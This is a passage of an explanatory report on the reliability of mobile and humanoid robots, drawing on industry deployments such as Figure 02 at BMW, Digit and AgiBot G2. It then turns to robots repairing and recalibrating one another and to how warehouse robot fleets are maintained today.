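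In a 34-month record of another mobile robot, tires and encoders, the sensors that measure how far a wheel or joint has turned, accounted for 73.8% of failures. Encoders were the least reliable component and the battery the most reliable. The time between failures ranged from 5 to 2,128 hours. An average would not show most of this, but the pattern is useful for planning because a stock of spare encoders and tires would have covered nearly three quarters of the failures.

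Both records describe research-era machines, so an 8-hour MTBF shouldn't be used to predict how a modern fleet will perform. The newest public figures for mobile robots in workplaces come mostly from makers of humanoids, who tend to report hours and completed tasks instead of failures.

### Figure 02 at BMW

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is the most detailed account by a manufacturer of its humanoid robot at work. Figure, an American robot company, placed its Figure 02 model at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and put them on a fixture, where industrial arms welded them. It worked ten-hour shifts Monday to Friday, loaded more than 90,000 parts and ran for more than 1,250 hours.

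Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" but gives no number. The forearm failed most often. It had to fit three directions of movement into a small, hot space. A circuit board inside it passed signals between the main computer and the wrist actuators. For the next model, Figure 03, the company removed that board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

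This engineering result is useful because it agrees with the laboratory evidence that hands and wrists are weak points, and it shows a company removing a troublesome part instead of just replacing it more often. But 1,250 hours is only about two and a half months of work for one robot in the illustrative fleet. At that fleet's assumed rate of one joint failure per 1,000 hours, a robot would average 1.25 joint failures in that time, with a 29% chance of none. Even 1,250 hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the MTBF was above about 420 hours.

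Figure separated resets from hardware trouble in its targets. It tracked interventions, or times when a person had to pause or reset the robot, and aimed for none per shift. It also wanted all three parts loaded correctly in more than 99% of cycles. At about 240 cycles per shift, three bad loads would put a robot just below that target. Figure published neither the number of interventions nor the success rate it achieved.

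The company has since retired Figure 02. Its successor began sorting parts at the same plant in June 2026 (Boeriu, 2026, *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*). The new wrist may well be better, but its reliability has to be measured separately.

### Digit's 65,000 hours

Agility Robotics has the largest published total of operating hours for a humanoid in commercial use. Its two-legged robot Digit, which mainly moves plastic totes and baskets of parts, has logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), published in September. GeekWire gave the same total in June, and *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) repeated it in November, so the company evidently doesn't update it often.

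The total is impressive for a humanoid but small for a reliability record. Agility's revenue estimates assume that a robot lasts five years. At the illustrative 6,000 hours a year, each robot would work 30,000 hours, so the whole fleet's total equals little more than two robots' working lives. The hours also came from earlier versions of Digit. Agility has more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5 but has built only about ten of the robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

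Digit's 65,000-hour total can't be converted to a mean time between failures without a count of failures. Digit would have had about 65 hardware failures at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, or six or seven at one per 10,000. Agility presumably knows the count, and publishing it would be more informative than reporting another 65,000 hours without it.

Agility reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task" at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. That figure excludes time a robot spends charging, waiting or broken.

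### The newest figures from China

The Chinese company AgiBot has deployed its G2 humanoid in a Longcheer tablet factory. IIoT World, which compiled company claims with the help of AI tools, reports that the robot ran for more than 140 hours without stopping, with a success rate above 99.9% and downtime below 4%. In June 2026, TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *全球首次人形机器人实现工段全覆盖* that eight humanoids were running a whole testing section of a tablet factory in Jiangxi province, handling about 3,000 products a day with a 99.9% success rate.

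A 99.9% success rate measures completed tasks rather than hardware reliability. At 3,000 products a day, it leaves about three unsuccessful tasks, which might all be tablets that the robot picked up again. A robot could also complete 99.9% of its tasks and then spend a week in the workshop.

The figure of less than 4% downtime is more useful to a maintenance planner, but it could mean an hour lost each day to resets, which calls for better software, or a four-day repair every 100 days, which calls for spare parts and a repairer. The 140-hour run doesn't show which pattern applies, since even a robot with an MTBF of only 200 hours would have a 50% chance of completing it.

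The G2's first weeks were harder than the headline figures suggest. *人形机器人的寿命短板* (Peng 彭, 2026) reports that AgiBot's staff expected an easy start when the robots entered the factory in December 2025, but then found and fixed dozens of problems in the software, hardware, communications and links to factory equipment. These problems belong to the early part of the bathtub curve, and the factory served as the test site for finding them.

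Peng also reports a complaint that some robot hands failed after about 50 lifts of a 5-kilogram object. The supplier, Inspire Robots, called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. The complaint and the test results could both be true, because a test machine can repeat one clean movement while a factory robot also bumps, twists and drops things. The robot company that bought the hands considered 10,000 uses without a breakdown the minimum for industrial work.

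Beijing's city government has set targets for humanoids to meet by 2028: a mean time between failures (MTBF) above 2,000 hours, a design life of more than five years, and an annual failure rate below 10% for core moving parts and hands, according to Cheng (程, 2026), in *小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标*. Most humanoids probably don't exceed 2,000 hours yet, since the city chose that figure as a goal for 2028.

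If the illustrative robots averaged exactly 2,000 hours between failures, each would fail three times a year and the fleet 600 times. That is half the number of failures assumed for joints alone, even though Beijing's target covers the whole robot. The 10% limit is harder to interpret because it depends on how much the robots work. Each core part would need an MTBF of about 57,000 hours if the robots ran for 6,000 hours a year, but only about 19,000 hours, close to the illustrative joint life, if they ran for 2,000.

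### What companies do not publish

Nexithon Technologies lists four missing statistics for Digit: how fast each robot moves totes, how many hours each has run, its uptime, and how often a person has to help. Nexithon, an investment-focused publisher, cares mainly about whether the robots pay for themselves, but the last three statistics also matter for upkeep. Figure's account of its robots at BMW has similar gaps.

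Hours per robot matter because 65,000 hours could come from a few old robots or many new ones, and only the old ones show wear. A useful record would also give the number of hardware failures, the parts that failed, the age of each part and the time each repair took, and it would count resets separately. Without such a record, an outsider can't tell whether a humanoid fails every 500 hours or every 5,000. The illustrative fleet would have 2,400 failures a year at the first rate and 240 at the second.

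Sales figures don't make up for the lack of failure data. Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, but only about 13% went to manufacturing and about 5% to warehousing, according to figures that Cheng cites from a Chinese research institute. Entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60%. A robot used only for weekend performances may go a long time between failures, but its record wouldn't show much about how often it would fail in daily work.

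### Which figures carry over to repair work

Nearly all these robots repeat one task or a few. A repair robot would switch between tasks such as pulling a server and opening another robot's wrist. Its loads, tools and postures would change, and so would the chances of a collision or a failed grasp. It might also spend much of the day waiting, which would reduce wear on its joints. The table shows which figures are still useful under those conditions.

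| Figure | Where it comes from | Use for robots doing varied repair work |
|---|---|---|
| MTBF of 40,000 to 100,000 hours | Makers of industrial arms (Sickler) | Too optimistic for planning |
| MTBF of about 5,000 to 21,000 hours | Calculated from *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* | Reasonable starting range for a fixed arm; optimistic for a humanoid |
| Most stops start outside the arm | Factory cells (Sickler; Alaka and colleagues) | The pattern carries over, the percentages don't |
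| MTBF of 8 hours | 13 mobile robots (Carlson and Murphy) | History only |
| 73.8% of failures from encoders and tires | One mobile robot over 34 months | A reason to stock the parts that fail most; the share itself doesn't carry over |
| Forearm as the top hardware failure point | Figure 02 at BMW (Figure) | Carries over as a warning about wrists; gives no failure rate |
| More than 65,000 operating hours | Digit at nine sites (Crowe) | No use without a count of failures |
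| 99.9% success, downtime below 4% | AgiBot's G2 on one production line (IIoT World) | Doesn't carry over; the robot repeats one task |
| MTBF above 2,000 hours | Beijing's target for 2028 (Cheng) | Usable as a planning assumption, but nobody has measured it |

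## What robots can do to repair and recalibrate each other

The illustrative fleet of 200 robots would have a little more than three joint failures a day at the assumed joint life. Today technicians would repair nearly all of them. Robots can already do some of the work at the start and end of a repair, which is mostly measuring, but people still have to do the middle, which involves handling screws and cables.

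### One failed elbow, from fault to return to work

Suppose an elbow actuator begins to bind in a two-armed wheeled robot. The first sign is probably that the motor draws more current than before for the same movement, or that the joint lags behind its commanded angle. The controller measures both and can stop the arm by itself. Interpreting the readings is less automatic. Diego Galar argues in Maintworld's *The Last Technician* that many robotic maintenance projects stall at this point, with robots collecting data while people decide and act.

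The next step is to identify the faulty part. A stiff elbow may have a worn reducer, a failing motor or a bad circuit board, but a repairer that swaps whole modules only needs to know whether the fault is in the elbow module or in the wiring that leads to it. The faulty robot can help by moving one joint at a time and comparing the motor current with a recording from when the arm was healthy. A wrong diagnosis uses up a spare and leaves the fault in place. Intermittent cable faults are easy to misdiagnose, and people still handle most of them.

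Software can also plan a repair that it cannot carry out. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) uses "self-repairing" for a robot that talks a person through the physical work. In its experiment, people repaired a hardware puzzle while talking with an animated robot. Such guidance could help an untrained person do a technician's job, but a site using it would still need human labor.

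Before the repair starts, the forearm needs support, because an elbow with a broken gear can let it drop. The power also has to be off, so a technician normally disconnects the battery and waits for any stored charge to drain. A second robot could do the same, and might have to, because a robot with a broken elbow may be unable to reach its own battery.

A wheeled robot with a bad elbow can drive itself to the workshop, but a collapsed humanoid has to be moved. Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, weighs 90 kilograms and can lift 30 kilograms for a sustained period or 50 briefly, according to the company's *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025). Two of them could lift a third only briefly, so a workshop run by robots would need a cart or hoist that they can operate.

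People do the next part almost entirely by hand. The repairer opens the cover, unplugs the power and data cables, removes the screws and lifts the elbow module away while something holds the forearm. To fit the spare, the repairer seats it squarely, starts each screw without crossing the threads, tightens the screws to the right torque and reconnects the cables. Cables are awkward for a robot to handle because they bend and don't stay where its camera last saw them.

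The robot then needs recalibration. Software does most of the calculation, though a person often sets up the equipment. For the final test, the robot moves its elbow slowly without a load, then at full speed, then with a known weight, while the controller checks current, temperature and position. A machine can run this test and check the results against the pass limits. Operators may still want a person to approve the robot's return to work near people or live servers.

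### What robots have replaced so far

Among maintenance tasks, robots are most advanced at swapping batteries. Atlas can swap its own battery in less than three minutes, according to Boston Dynamics. Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech, takes about as long, and *Meet Walker S2* (Lin, 2025) reports that it needs neither a shutdown nor human help. The robot has two batteries, so it can run on one while its arms change the other.

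These are the makers' own claims, but swapping batteries suits a robot well because the battery is always in the same place and there is nothing to diagnose. It is also the most frequent part swap. With the four-hour packs assumed earlier, each illustrative robot would change batteries 1,500 times a year, compared with about six joint failures. The same movement can replace a worn-out pack with a new one, as long as somebody has put the new pack in the charging rack.

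Replacing a limb on Atlas, by contrast, is a job for the customer's staff. Boston Dynamics advertises that the limbs can be replaced in the field in under five minutes, and it promises training and certification for customers' "onsite maintenance teams". The specification sheet also lists a "customer self-repair certification", where "self" means the customer rather than the robot. The five-minute figure is still encouraging for robots that do repairs, because a limb that a person can change that fast probably has few fasteners and connections.

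*Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves* (Ackerman, 2019) describes an early demonstration of self-repair at the University of Tokyo. A PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, tightened its own screws and fitted itself with hooks for carrying things. The researchers gave it design data with the exact position of every screw. It couldn't directly sense a loose screw, but it could detect when its pose no longer matched its digital model. In tight spots it had to turn an Allen wrench a little, let go and grip it again. It couldn't reach every part of its body, and Ackerman suggests that a second robot could help with the rest.

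The closest case to one robot repairing another is in *ALOHA Unleashed* (Zhao, Tompson et al., 2024), which trained a pair of low-cost arms at Google DeepMind to replace a robot's finger. The arms pulled the old finger out of a slot, picked up a new one, turned it the right way round and inserted it with millimeter tolerance. They succeeded in 75% of 20 trials, without human control. They had learned from 5,247 demonstrations in which people operated the arms remotely. The arms sometimes failed when the new finger started in an unfamiliar position, such as upside down.

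New Atlas' *AI-powered robots can now autonomously repair other bots* reports that the finger belonged to another DeepMind robot and that the video was one continuous shot. The headline is fair, but the finger simply slides into a slot, and the task involved no screws, wiring or diagnosis. No public demonstration up to early December 2026 appears to show a robot autonomously replacing another robot's actuator or complete hand.

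Researchers at Columbia University built robots out of identical parts. In *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025), each part is a motorized bar, 28 centimeters long when contracted, with magnets at both ends that latch onto other bars. Six bars can form a pyramid that crawls, and a seventh serves as a walking stick. The paper's 2024 preprint describes how such a robot replaced a "dead" walking stick. It latched onto a spare bar on the floor, dropped the old one, toppled over twice to get into position and picked up the spare. This took about six minutes.

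A person controlled the bars from a keyboard in all the physical experiments, sometimes by starting a prepared sequence of movements. The "dead" bar hadn't broken down; its program made it contract and let go, as it would with a low battery. The robot could pick up the replacement only because the floor sloped. The experiment shows that exchange becomes mechanically simple when every part is the same and the connectors align themselves, but this design sacrifices strength. Two connectors separate at a pull of about 14 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.4 kilograms, while an Atlas arm has to hold 20 kilograms.

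### What disassembly robots show about screws

Recycling plants have more experience than robot workshops with machines that take other machines apart. *Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions* (Ishikura, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a two-armed system from Panasonic and the University of Osaka on 120 discarded air-conditioner units. The system had to find and remove about 20 screws per unit and take off the covers. It finished 72 units and failed on 20. The paper excludes the other 28 because of seized screws, bent covers, mud or spider webs, which gives a success rate of 78% on the remaining 92. A repair workshop can't exclude hard cases so easily, so the more relevant figure is 72 of 120, or 60%.

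This is difficult because each unit has many screws. If a robot succeeds with each screw 95% of the time, it gets through 20 screws only 36% of the time (0.95^20). To finish 90% of units, it has to succeed with 99.5% of screws. The Panasonic system exceeded that rate at finding screws, detecting 3,064 of 3,070 (99.8%) on a test rig. But finding a screw is only the first step, and many of the real units were dirty or damaged.

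Robots have had similar results with batteries. In *Vision-Guided Dual-Arm Humanoid Robotic Disassembly* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two robot arms took apart a dummy pack of 21 cells. They succeeded in eight of ten runs, averaging six minutes, though a person had to remove one thin bracket each time because the gripper couldn't grasp it. The arms took turns holding the pack and pulling cells out, a useful technique for robot repair because it requires no clamp.

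Larger packs depend even more on screws. In *Robotic Agentic Platform for Intelligent Electric Vehicle Disassembly* (2026), 10 of the 12 steps in dismantling an electric car's battery are spent unscrewing the top cover. The tests covered one battery type, and in the planned next version people would still handle the parts the robot can't manipulate and help with tool changes. *Graph-Based Adaptive Planning for Coordinated Dual-Arm Robotic Disassembly of Electronic Devices (eGRAP)* (2026) also treats a firm grip on each fastener as critical, and recommends checking contact as well as looking, so the tool doesn't slip and damage the screw.

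A robot workshop handles cleaner machines than a recycling plant does, has their design files, and can spend more time on each one. An earlier system that Ishikura and colleagues describe removed every screw within two attempts but took 30 to 55 seconds for each one. That is too slow for a plant that opens hundreds of units a day, but an elbow with a dozen screws would take at most 11 minutes. Unlike a recycler, though, the workshop has to put the machine back together.

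### Joint zeros and the error at the hand

After the new elbow is in place, the robot needs to know exactly where it is. The position sensor measures how far the joint has turned from a zero mark, and the software has to know which arm position that mark stands for. For small angles, a mistake at the joint moves the hand by the reach times the angle in radians. An error of 0.1° is 0.00175 radians, so for a shoulder and a reach of 0.8 meters:

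0.8 m × 0.00175 = 0.0014 m, or 1.4 mm

That is almost twice the 0.75 millimeters of error that Ishikura and colleagues could allow for removing a screw. The same 0.1° at an elbow 0.4 meters from the hand would move the hand by 0.7 millimeters, nearly the whole allowance.

Kinematic calibration finds such errors by comparing where the hand should be with where it is. The robot moves through a set of poses while a camera or other instrument measures the hand. Software then looks for the corrections δ that make this sum as small as possible:

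Σ ‖xᵢ − f(qᵢ + δ)‖²

Here qᵢ are the joint readings in pose i, f is the hand position that the design model calculates from them, and xᵢ is the measured position. This is the method of least squares, which averages measurement noise over many poses instead of relying on any one of them. The unknowns can also include the lengths of the arm's links and the tilt of each joint.

Suppose only the new elbow needs calibrating, and the camera finds the hand 2.6, 2.9 and 2.8 millimeters from its calculated position in three poses, always in the direction the elbow turns. If the hand is 400 millimeters from the elbow, the least-squares estimate of the elbow's angular error is the average of these distances divided by 400, or 2.77 / 400 = 0.0069 radians. The software corrects the elbow's zero by about 0.4°.

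When more than one joint has an unknown error, the choice of poses matters. If the arm is straight and the axes are parallel, a 0.1° error in the shoulder and a 0.2° error in the elbow each move the hand 1.4 millimeters in the same direction. The two errors can't be distinguished by measuring the hand's position until the elbow bends. This is a reason to recalibrate after every exchange instead of letting errors build up in several joints.

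### Calibrating without outside help

Factories often use laser trackers or printed targets to measure the hand's position. *OmniCalib* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's own body instead. A depth camera in the chest of AgiBot's A3 Ultra humanoid records the arms as they move. The software compares millions of measured surface points with the robot's design model, then adjusts the camera's position and the zero positions of all 14 arm joints until the points lie on the model's surface.

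As a test, the researchers shifted the joint zeros by up to 0.58°, and the method recovered the shifts to within 0.006°. That is far finer than the 0.1° the paper uses as the resolution of the joint sensors, so the result shows that the method can find a known change, but not that the arm is within 0.006° of its true zero. This method and a marker-based one placed the chest camera 7 millimeters and 1° apart. The paper calls this agreement, which is generous, because the difference is about as large as the correction itself and 1° amounts to almost 9 millimeters at a distance of half a meter.

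Legs need another approach because the cameras rarely see the feet. *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a standing robot's feet don't move. While the robot squats and leans, the calculated position of one foot relative to the other should stay constant. If it changes, the joint zeros are wrong, and a least-squares fit finds the corrections that keep the relative position most constant. A sensor in the pelvis supplies the direction of gravity. The typical error in foot height fell from 4.3 to 2.2 millimeters on one AgiBot model and from 8.0 to 1.4 millimeters on another.

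The method can't fully separate errors in the hip, knee and ankle, because all three joints tilt the foot in the same direction and a 1° error could come from any of them. On the A3, the researchers have the robot stand with straight legs for about five seconds and take the knee's angle from the design model. They note that this picks one plausible answer without measuring the knee. The robot must also be aligned well enough to stand, so a badly misaligned new hip would need a rough adjustment first.

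### Cameras and force sensors

A robot with a camera on its wrist has to know where the camera sits relative to the hand. The standard method is to keep a marker still and look at it from different arm poses. Between two poses, the joint readings give the hand's motion, A, and the change in the marker's appearance gives the camera's motion, B. If X is the fixed offset between hand and camera, then

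AX = XB

because moving the hand and then crossing over to the camera leads to the same place as crossing over first and then moving with the camera. One motion doesn't determine X, so the robot repeats the procedure with rotations in different directions. Chen and colleagues used at least ten poses and a 50-millimeter printed marker.

The joint zeros have to be corrected first, because errors in them make A wrong. Lu and colleagues therefore set the arm and chest corrections before they calculate the position of each wrist camera, using views of the opposite wrist instead of a marker. The left wrist camera was 10.6 millimeters and 1.7° off from the design model, enough that an uncorrected robot would have missed almost any screw.

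Robots can tolerate some of this error by looking again at close range. In Chen and colleagues' system, the wrist camera takes a new picture just before each precise movement and corrects the target. Zhao and colleagues didn't calibrate DeepMind's finger-replacing arms at all, and suggest that the arms learned to steer by what the cameras showed. This is promising for module exchange, but a 75% success rate is too low for regular work. At that rate, 300 of the 1,200 joint repairs a year assumed for the illustrative fleet would fail the first time.

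Force sensors drift as well. A typical wrist sensor measures how much a piece of metal bends, and temperature changes or a hard knock can shift its zero. The robot can correct this using the weight of its own hand. Suppose the sensor reads 12 newtons with the hand pointing down and −8 newtons with it pointing up. Turning the hand over reverses the sign of its weight in the reading but leaves the zero error unchanged, so the error is (12 − 8)/2 = 2 newtons and the hand weighs (12 + 8)/2 = 10 newtons. In practice, the robot takes readings in more orientations and estimates both values by least squares. If the hand's true weight is known, comparing it with the estimate also shows whether the sensor's scale is too high or too low. OmniCalib doesn't cover force sensors yet.

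| Calibration | What the robot can do alone | When it needs an external reference |
|---|---|---|
| Arm joint zeros | Watch its own arms with a depth camera | When a link has bent, so that the design model is wrong |
| Leg joint zeros | Stand in several poses on a level floor | When it can't stand, or when the knee's design angle is unreliable |
| Camera to hand | Look at its other wrist | When it has only one arm: a fixed marker |
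| Force-sensor zero | Hold its hand in several orientations | Not normally needed |
| Force-sensor scale | Weigh its own hand, if the weight is known | After a change of hand or tool: a known weight |
| Accuracy below a millimeter over a large space | Refine individual movements by camera | Usually: a tracker or a calibration jig |

Self-calibration makes a robot's parts consistent with one another and with its design model. If a fall has bent the forearm, the software may mask the bend by adjusting several joint zeros, and the arm will be accurate in some poses and wrong in others. An external reference would expose the error. This could be a marker plate bolted to the workshop wall or a recently calibrated second robot, so a person with a laser tracker isn't required.

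Recalibration can also be slow without causing much trouble. Ishikura and colleagues attached a jig to each robot's arm and moved the arm through 2,736 points, which took about four and a half hours without supervision. If all 1,200 joint repairs needed such a session, the sessions would use 5,400 of the illustrative fleet's 1.2 million robot-hours a year, or less than half a percent. Removing the need for a person to fit the jig matters more than shortening the session.

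### Working on with a damaged joint

A robot doesn't always need immediate repair. Robotics Center (2026) reports that DARCON, a controller inspired by stick insects, lets legged robots adapt to losing a limb and continue their mission. A robot with a weak elbow could lift lighter loads with that arm or use its other arm for heavy work.

Robots made of many modules may be able to spread the damage across more parts. More modules normally mean more failures, as with the illustrative robot's 20 joints, but IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday* (2026) features a modular robot that becomes more reliable as it gains modules.

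In soft robots, adapting to damage and recalibrating after a repair can be the same process. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes a wrist made of flexible actuators whose software learns how the wrist now responds, whether the change came from a tear or a patch. According to the paper, this is faster than many traditional calibration procedures. But soft actuators are weak and imprecise, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an arm that has to align a tool with a screw.

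A few materials can repair themselves. *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) describes a one-legged test robot with a tendon module containing an alloy that melts at 47 °C. After a hard landing broke the module, the robot's movement sloshed the liquid metal and broke up the oxide film that would have weakened the bond. The healed leg then did 13 squats. The method worked well for a tendon but would not repair a worn bearing.

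Adaptation can reduce the number of workshop visits. Suppose that half of the illustrative fleet's joint failures are mild enough to work around, and that a robot with one such failure keeps working until its next failure, when the workshop fixes both. Two thirds of failures would then lead to a visit, so the fleet's 1,200 failures a year would mean 800 visits. The fleet would still need 1,200 replacement actuators a year. It might need more, because the remaining joints would carry extra load. By Harmonic Drive's formula, a 26% increase in average torque halves a gear's life.

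### Designing robots for robot repairers

Most machines are designed for people to repair. Galar points out that the maintainability standard published in 2025 doesn't specify who does the maintenance, so it is implicitly written for people. A technician can feel for a connector that is hard to see, but a shiny surface or a label that its camera can't read may stop a robot. Maintworld therefore calls for machines that are "legible" as well as accessible, so that a robot can identify each part and sense its condition.

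Galar also warns that a task can't be automated safely if people can't do it reliably by remote control. The rule is a little too strict, since a robot can react to forces that a remote operator doesn't feel. But it is an easy way to test a new design, and it fits the finger-replacing arms, which learned from thousands of remote-controlled examples.

Several design choices would make the elbow easier to replace. Captive screws stay attached to the module when loose, so the robot can't drop them. Guide pins align the module before the screws engage and, if precise enough, also reduce the error left for calibration. Blind-mating connectors have tapered guides that let the power and data lines connect as the module slides in, so the robot doesn't have to handle a loose cable. Similarly, Canadarm2's joints have one bolt that connects all the lines.

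The repairer's tools can also tolerate small errors. The Panasonic screwdriver has springs and a cone that guide the bit into the screw head when the aim is slightly off. Ishikura and colleagues still call for "Robot-Friendly Design" of the appliances, with fewer screws in better places. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), on space settlements, also calls for grip points for robots and access for diagnosis and calibration.

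Building robots from few types of parts may help most. If each type of actuator needed its own repair skill, and each skill took as many demonstrations as DeepMind's finger replacement, a robot with 20 types would require about 105,000 demonstrations. A robot with three types would require about 16,000. Newer training methods may need far fewer examples, but the simpler robot would still need proportionally fewer. Boston Dynamics (2026) says the current Atlas has significantly fewer unique parts than before, mainly for the sake of manufacturing, but the change would also help robots repair it.

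Smaller replacement modules save material but require more exact diagnosis and more delicate work. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* considers a hypothetical fleet of 100 machines, each weighing 500 kilograms, with a failure rate of 0.08 per machine per year. Replacing every failed machine whole takes 4,000 kilograms of new equipment a year. If a 100-kilogram module is enough to fix 80% of failures, the total falls to 1,440 kilograms.

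### Why component repair is harder

Opening the elbow module to replace its bearing takes the same compromise much further. Grit can ruin a new bearing, and many bearings fit so tightly that installing them requires a press. Pushing on the wrong ring dents the tracks the balls run on, and the damage may not show until the elbow is back in use.

Gears are hard for robots to assemble too. Zhao and colleagues also had their robot arms push three plastic gears onto a base so that the teeth meshed. The arms placed at least one gear in 95% of trials, at least two in 75% and all three in 40%. A strain wave reducer tolerates less error than these plastic gears. If its teeth mesh unevenly, it may still turn, but it will vibrate and wear out early.

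Small chances of failure also compound over the many steps of a robot repair. Suppose an elbow exchange takes 14 separate operations, such as removing or tightening a screw, and a bearing replacement takes 60. At an assumed 99% success rate per operation, the exchange succeeds 87% of the time and the bearing replacement 55%. If the robot can notice each failure and try once more, the bearing replacement succeeds 99% of the time. But a second attempt helps only if the first did no damage, such as stripping a thread or denting a bearing.

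A fleet might therefore leave component repair to a special workstation with clamps, presses and test equipment, while ordinary robots exchange the modules. The workstation would handle only known types of actuator and hold each one in the same position every time, which would remove much of the uncertainty that makes robots fail in recycling plants. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* notes that a service robot "is itself a dependency," and the workstation too would need maintenance.

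## How working robot fleets are kept running today

In warehouses and factories, people do nearly all the repairs that a robot workshop would have to take over. The number of technicians per robot therefore gives a rough idea of how much labor robot upkeep takes, though few companies publish this figure. A few robots work in orbit, inside radioactive vessels or on Mars, where people can hardly reach them, so their engineers have had to plan for failures without counting on a technician on site.

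### Amazon's warehouses

*Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Amazon has well over a million robots and roughly as many employees. Many of the robots are low, wheeled units that carry shelves or parcels, and others are arms that sort parcels. Much of their upkeep is manual. In the recruiting video described in Amazon's *Transcript*, technicians hit a conveyor belt with a hammer to measure its frequency, which rises with tension. They also check motors and bearings for ultrasonic noise and inspect the turntables on the wheeled robots.

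The best staffing figures come from a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, that Amazon uses as a template for future sites. *Amazon plans to replace more than half a million jobs with robots* (Weise, 2025) reports that the site has 1,000 robots and 2,000 employees, including more than 160 robotics technicians, or about one technician for every six robots. If each technician works 2,000 hours a year and the site runs around the clock, about 37 are on duty at any one time, or one for every 27 robots.

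Six robots per technician is probably too low. Fortune (2024) put the number of mobile robots at Shreveport in the thousands, and 3,000 robots would mean about 19 per technician. The technicians also look after other machines. Amazon's *Senior Mechatronics & Robotics Technician*, a job advertisement for the site, describes installing and repairing automated packaging and distribution equipment. But people who aren't technicians also help the robots. Fortune describes a worker using a joystick to steer a stalled robot.

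Shreveport's ratio of six robots per technician can't hold across Amazon. A million robots would require about 160,000 technicians, but Amazon's apprenticeship program for these jobs had taken in almost 5,000 people since 2019. Amazon also hires technicians from outside the program, but it is very unlikely to hire 30 times as many that way. Shreveport probably needs more technicians per robot than older warehouses because it has more arms and sorting machines.

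Amazon expects automation to create maintenance work, and says its most automated sites will need 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering. In an undated article, an Amazon engineering director expected the company to need up to three times as many maintenance technicians as it had then. Shreveport has ten times as much robotics as the company's previous leading site, according to Heise's *Amazon.com*. If the 30% and tenfold figures used the same baseline, each maintenance employee would look after nearly eight times as much robotics (10 / 1.3). The baselines may differ, however, and a warehouse with few robots still needs people to maintain its conveyors.

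Automation has also added monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting work at a warehouse in Tracy, California, according to Stenlund's (2026) *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, which draws on a visit by Business Insider. The site has hundreds of robots, but without a count of technicians there is no ratio to compare with Shreveport's.

At Shreveport's ratio, the illustrative fleet of 200 robots would have 32 technicians. They would work 64,000 hours a year, or 53 hours for each of the 1,200 assumed joint failures. Replacing a joint module should take far less than that, so the technicians could handle every failure and still have most of their time for inspections, jams and other equipment. A robot workshop that could only replace joints would therefore do just part of the technicians' work.

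The wages also show how much an operator could save by automating repairs. Shreveport's technicians earn at least $24.45 an hour, or about $49,000 a year. For the illustrative fleet, that comes to about $1.6 million a year, or $7,800 per robot, before benefits. A repair system that cost much more than this would make sense only where technicians were scarce or couldn't reach the robots. Amazon's robotics team wants to automate 75% of the company's operations, according to Weise. But Amazon describes looking after robots as a job of the future, and in comments to Fortune it dismissed the idea of "lights out" warehouses.

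### Depots and service contracts

Robotaxis get most of their upkeep at depots. Waymo's driverless cars return there to be charged and cleaned, and workers inspect the sensors and tires and make repairs. In several cities, Waymo pays other companies to run the depots. A car that can still drive brings itself in, which avoids one of the harder steps in repairing a humanoid, getting it to the repair site. But people do the physical work once the car arrives. The ratio of cars to technicians is unknown because there is no public count of technicians.

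Factories often buy upkeep for their robot arms from the maker or a specialist firm. A typical contract covers scheduled inspections and greasing, repair visits, and access to spare parts. Some also include remote monitoring. The customer's own staff deal with small stoppages. One visiting technician may serve dozens of factories, so a customer can't tell from its robot count how many technicians keep the robots running.

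Robotic lift trucks are a simpler case because most of their parts are the same as on ordinary lift trucks. *Maintaining robotic lift trucks* (Michel, 2022) reports that the technicians who service the wheels of manual trucks usually service the robotic ones too. One person can do the pre-shift safety check for a small group of trucks and can quickly learn to clean a sensor. Jeff Christensen of Seegrid, which makes such trucks, says they need almost no unplanned repairs because they drive so consistently, but he has a commercial interest in that claim, and it doesn't specify a failure rate. A robot made largely of familiar parts can rely on an existing trade of repairers and an existing supply of spares, which a humanoid does not have.

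Seegrid also sells its trucks as a service, with repair visits included. Agility Robotics offers its warehouse humanoids the same way. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Corpuz and Bogle, 2026), by two Agility engineers, describes making the software behind the service more reliable. Under such a contract, the supplier usually pays for breakdowns, which gives it a reason to build robots that are easy to repair. The arrangement also moves the technicians off the customer's payroll, so a warehouse may appear to need fewer people than it does.

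### A repair van for humanoids

In September 2026 the Japanese company GMO presented a van that it calls the Humanoid Ambulance. The van carries engineers, diagnostic equipment, tools, spare parts and a spare humanoid, according to *Japánban kifejlesztettek egy mentőautót, ami emberek megmentése helyett robotokat javít meg* (Vörös, 2026). The engineers try to repair the broken robot on site. If they can't, the spare takes over and the van brings the broken one to GMO's laboratory in Shibuya, Tokyo.

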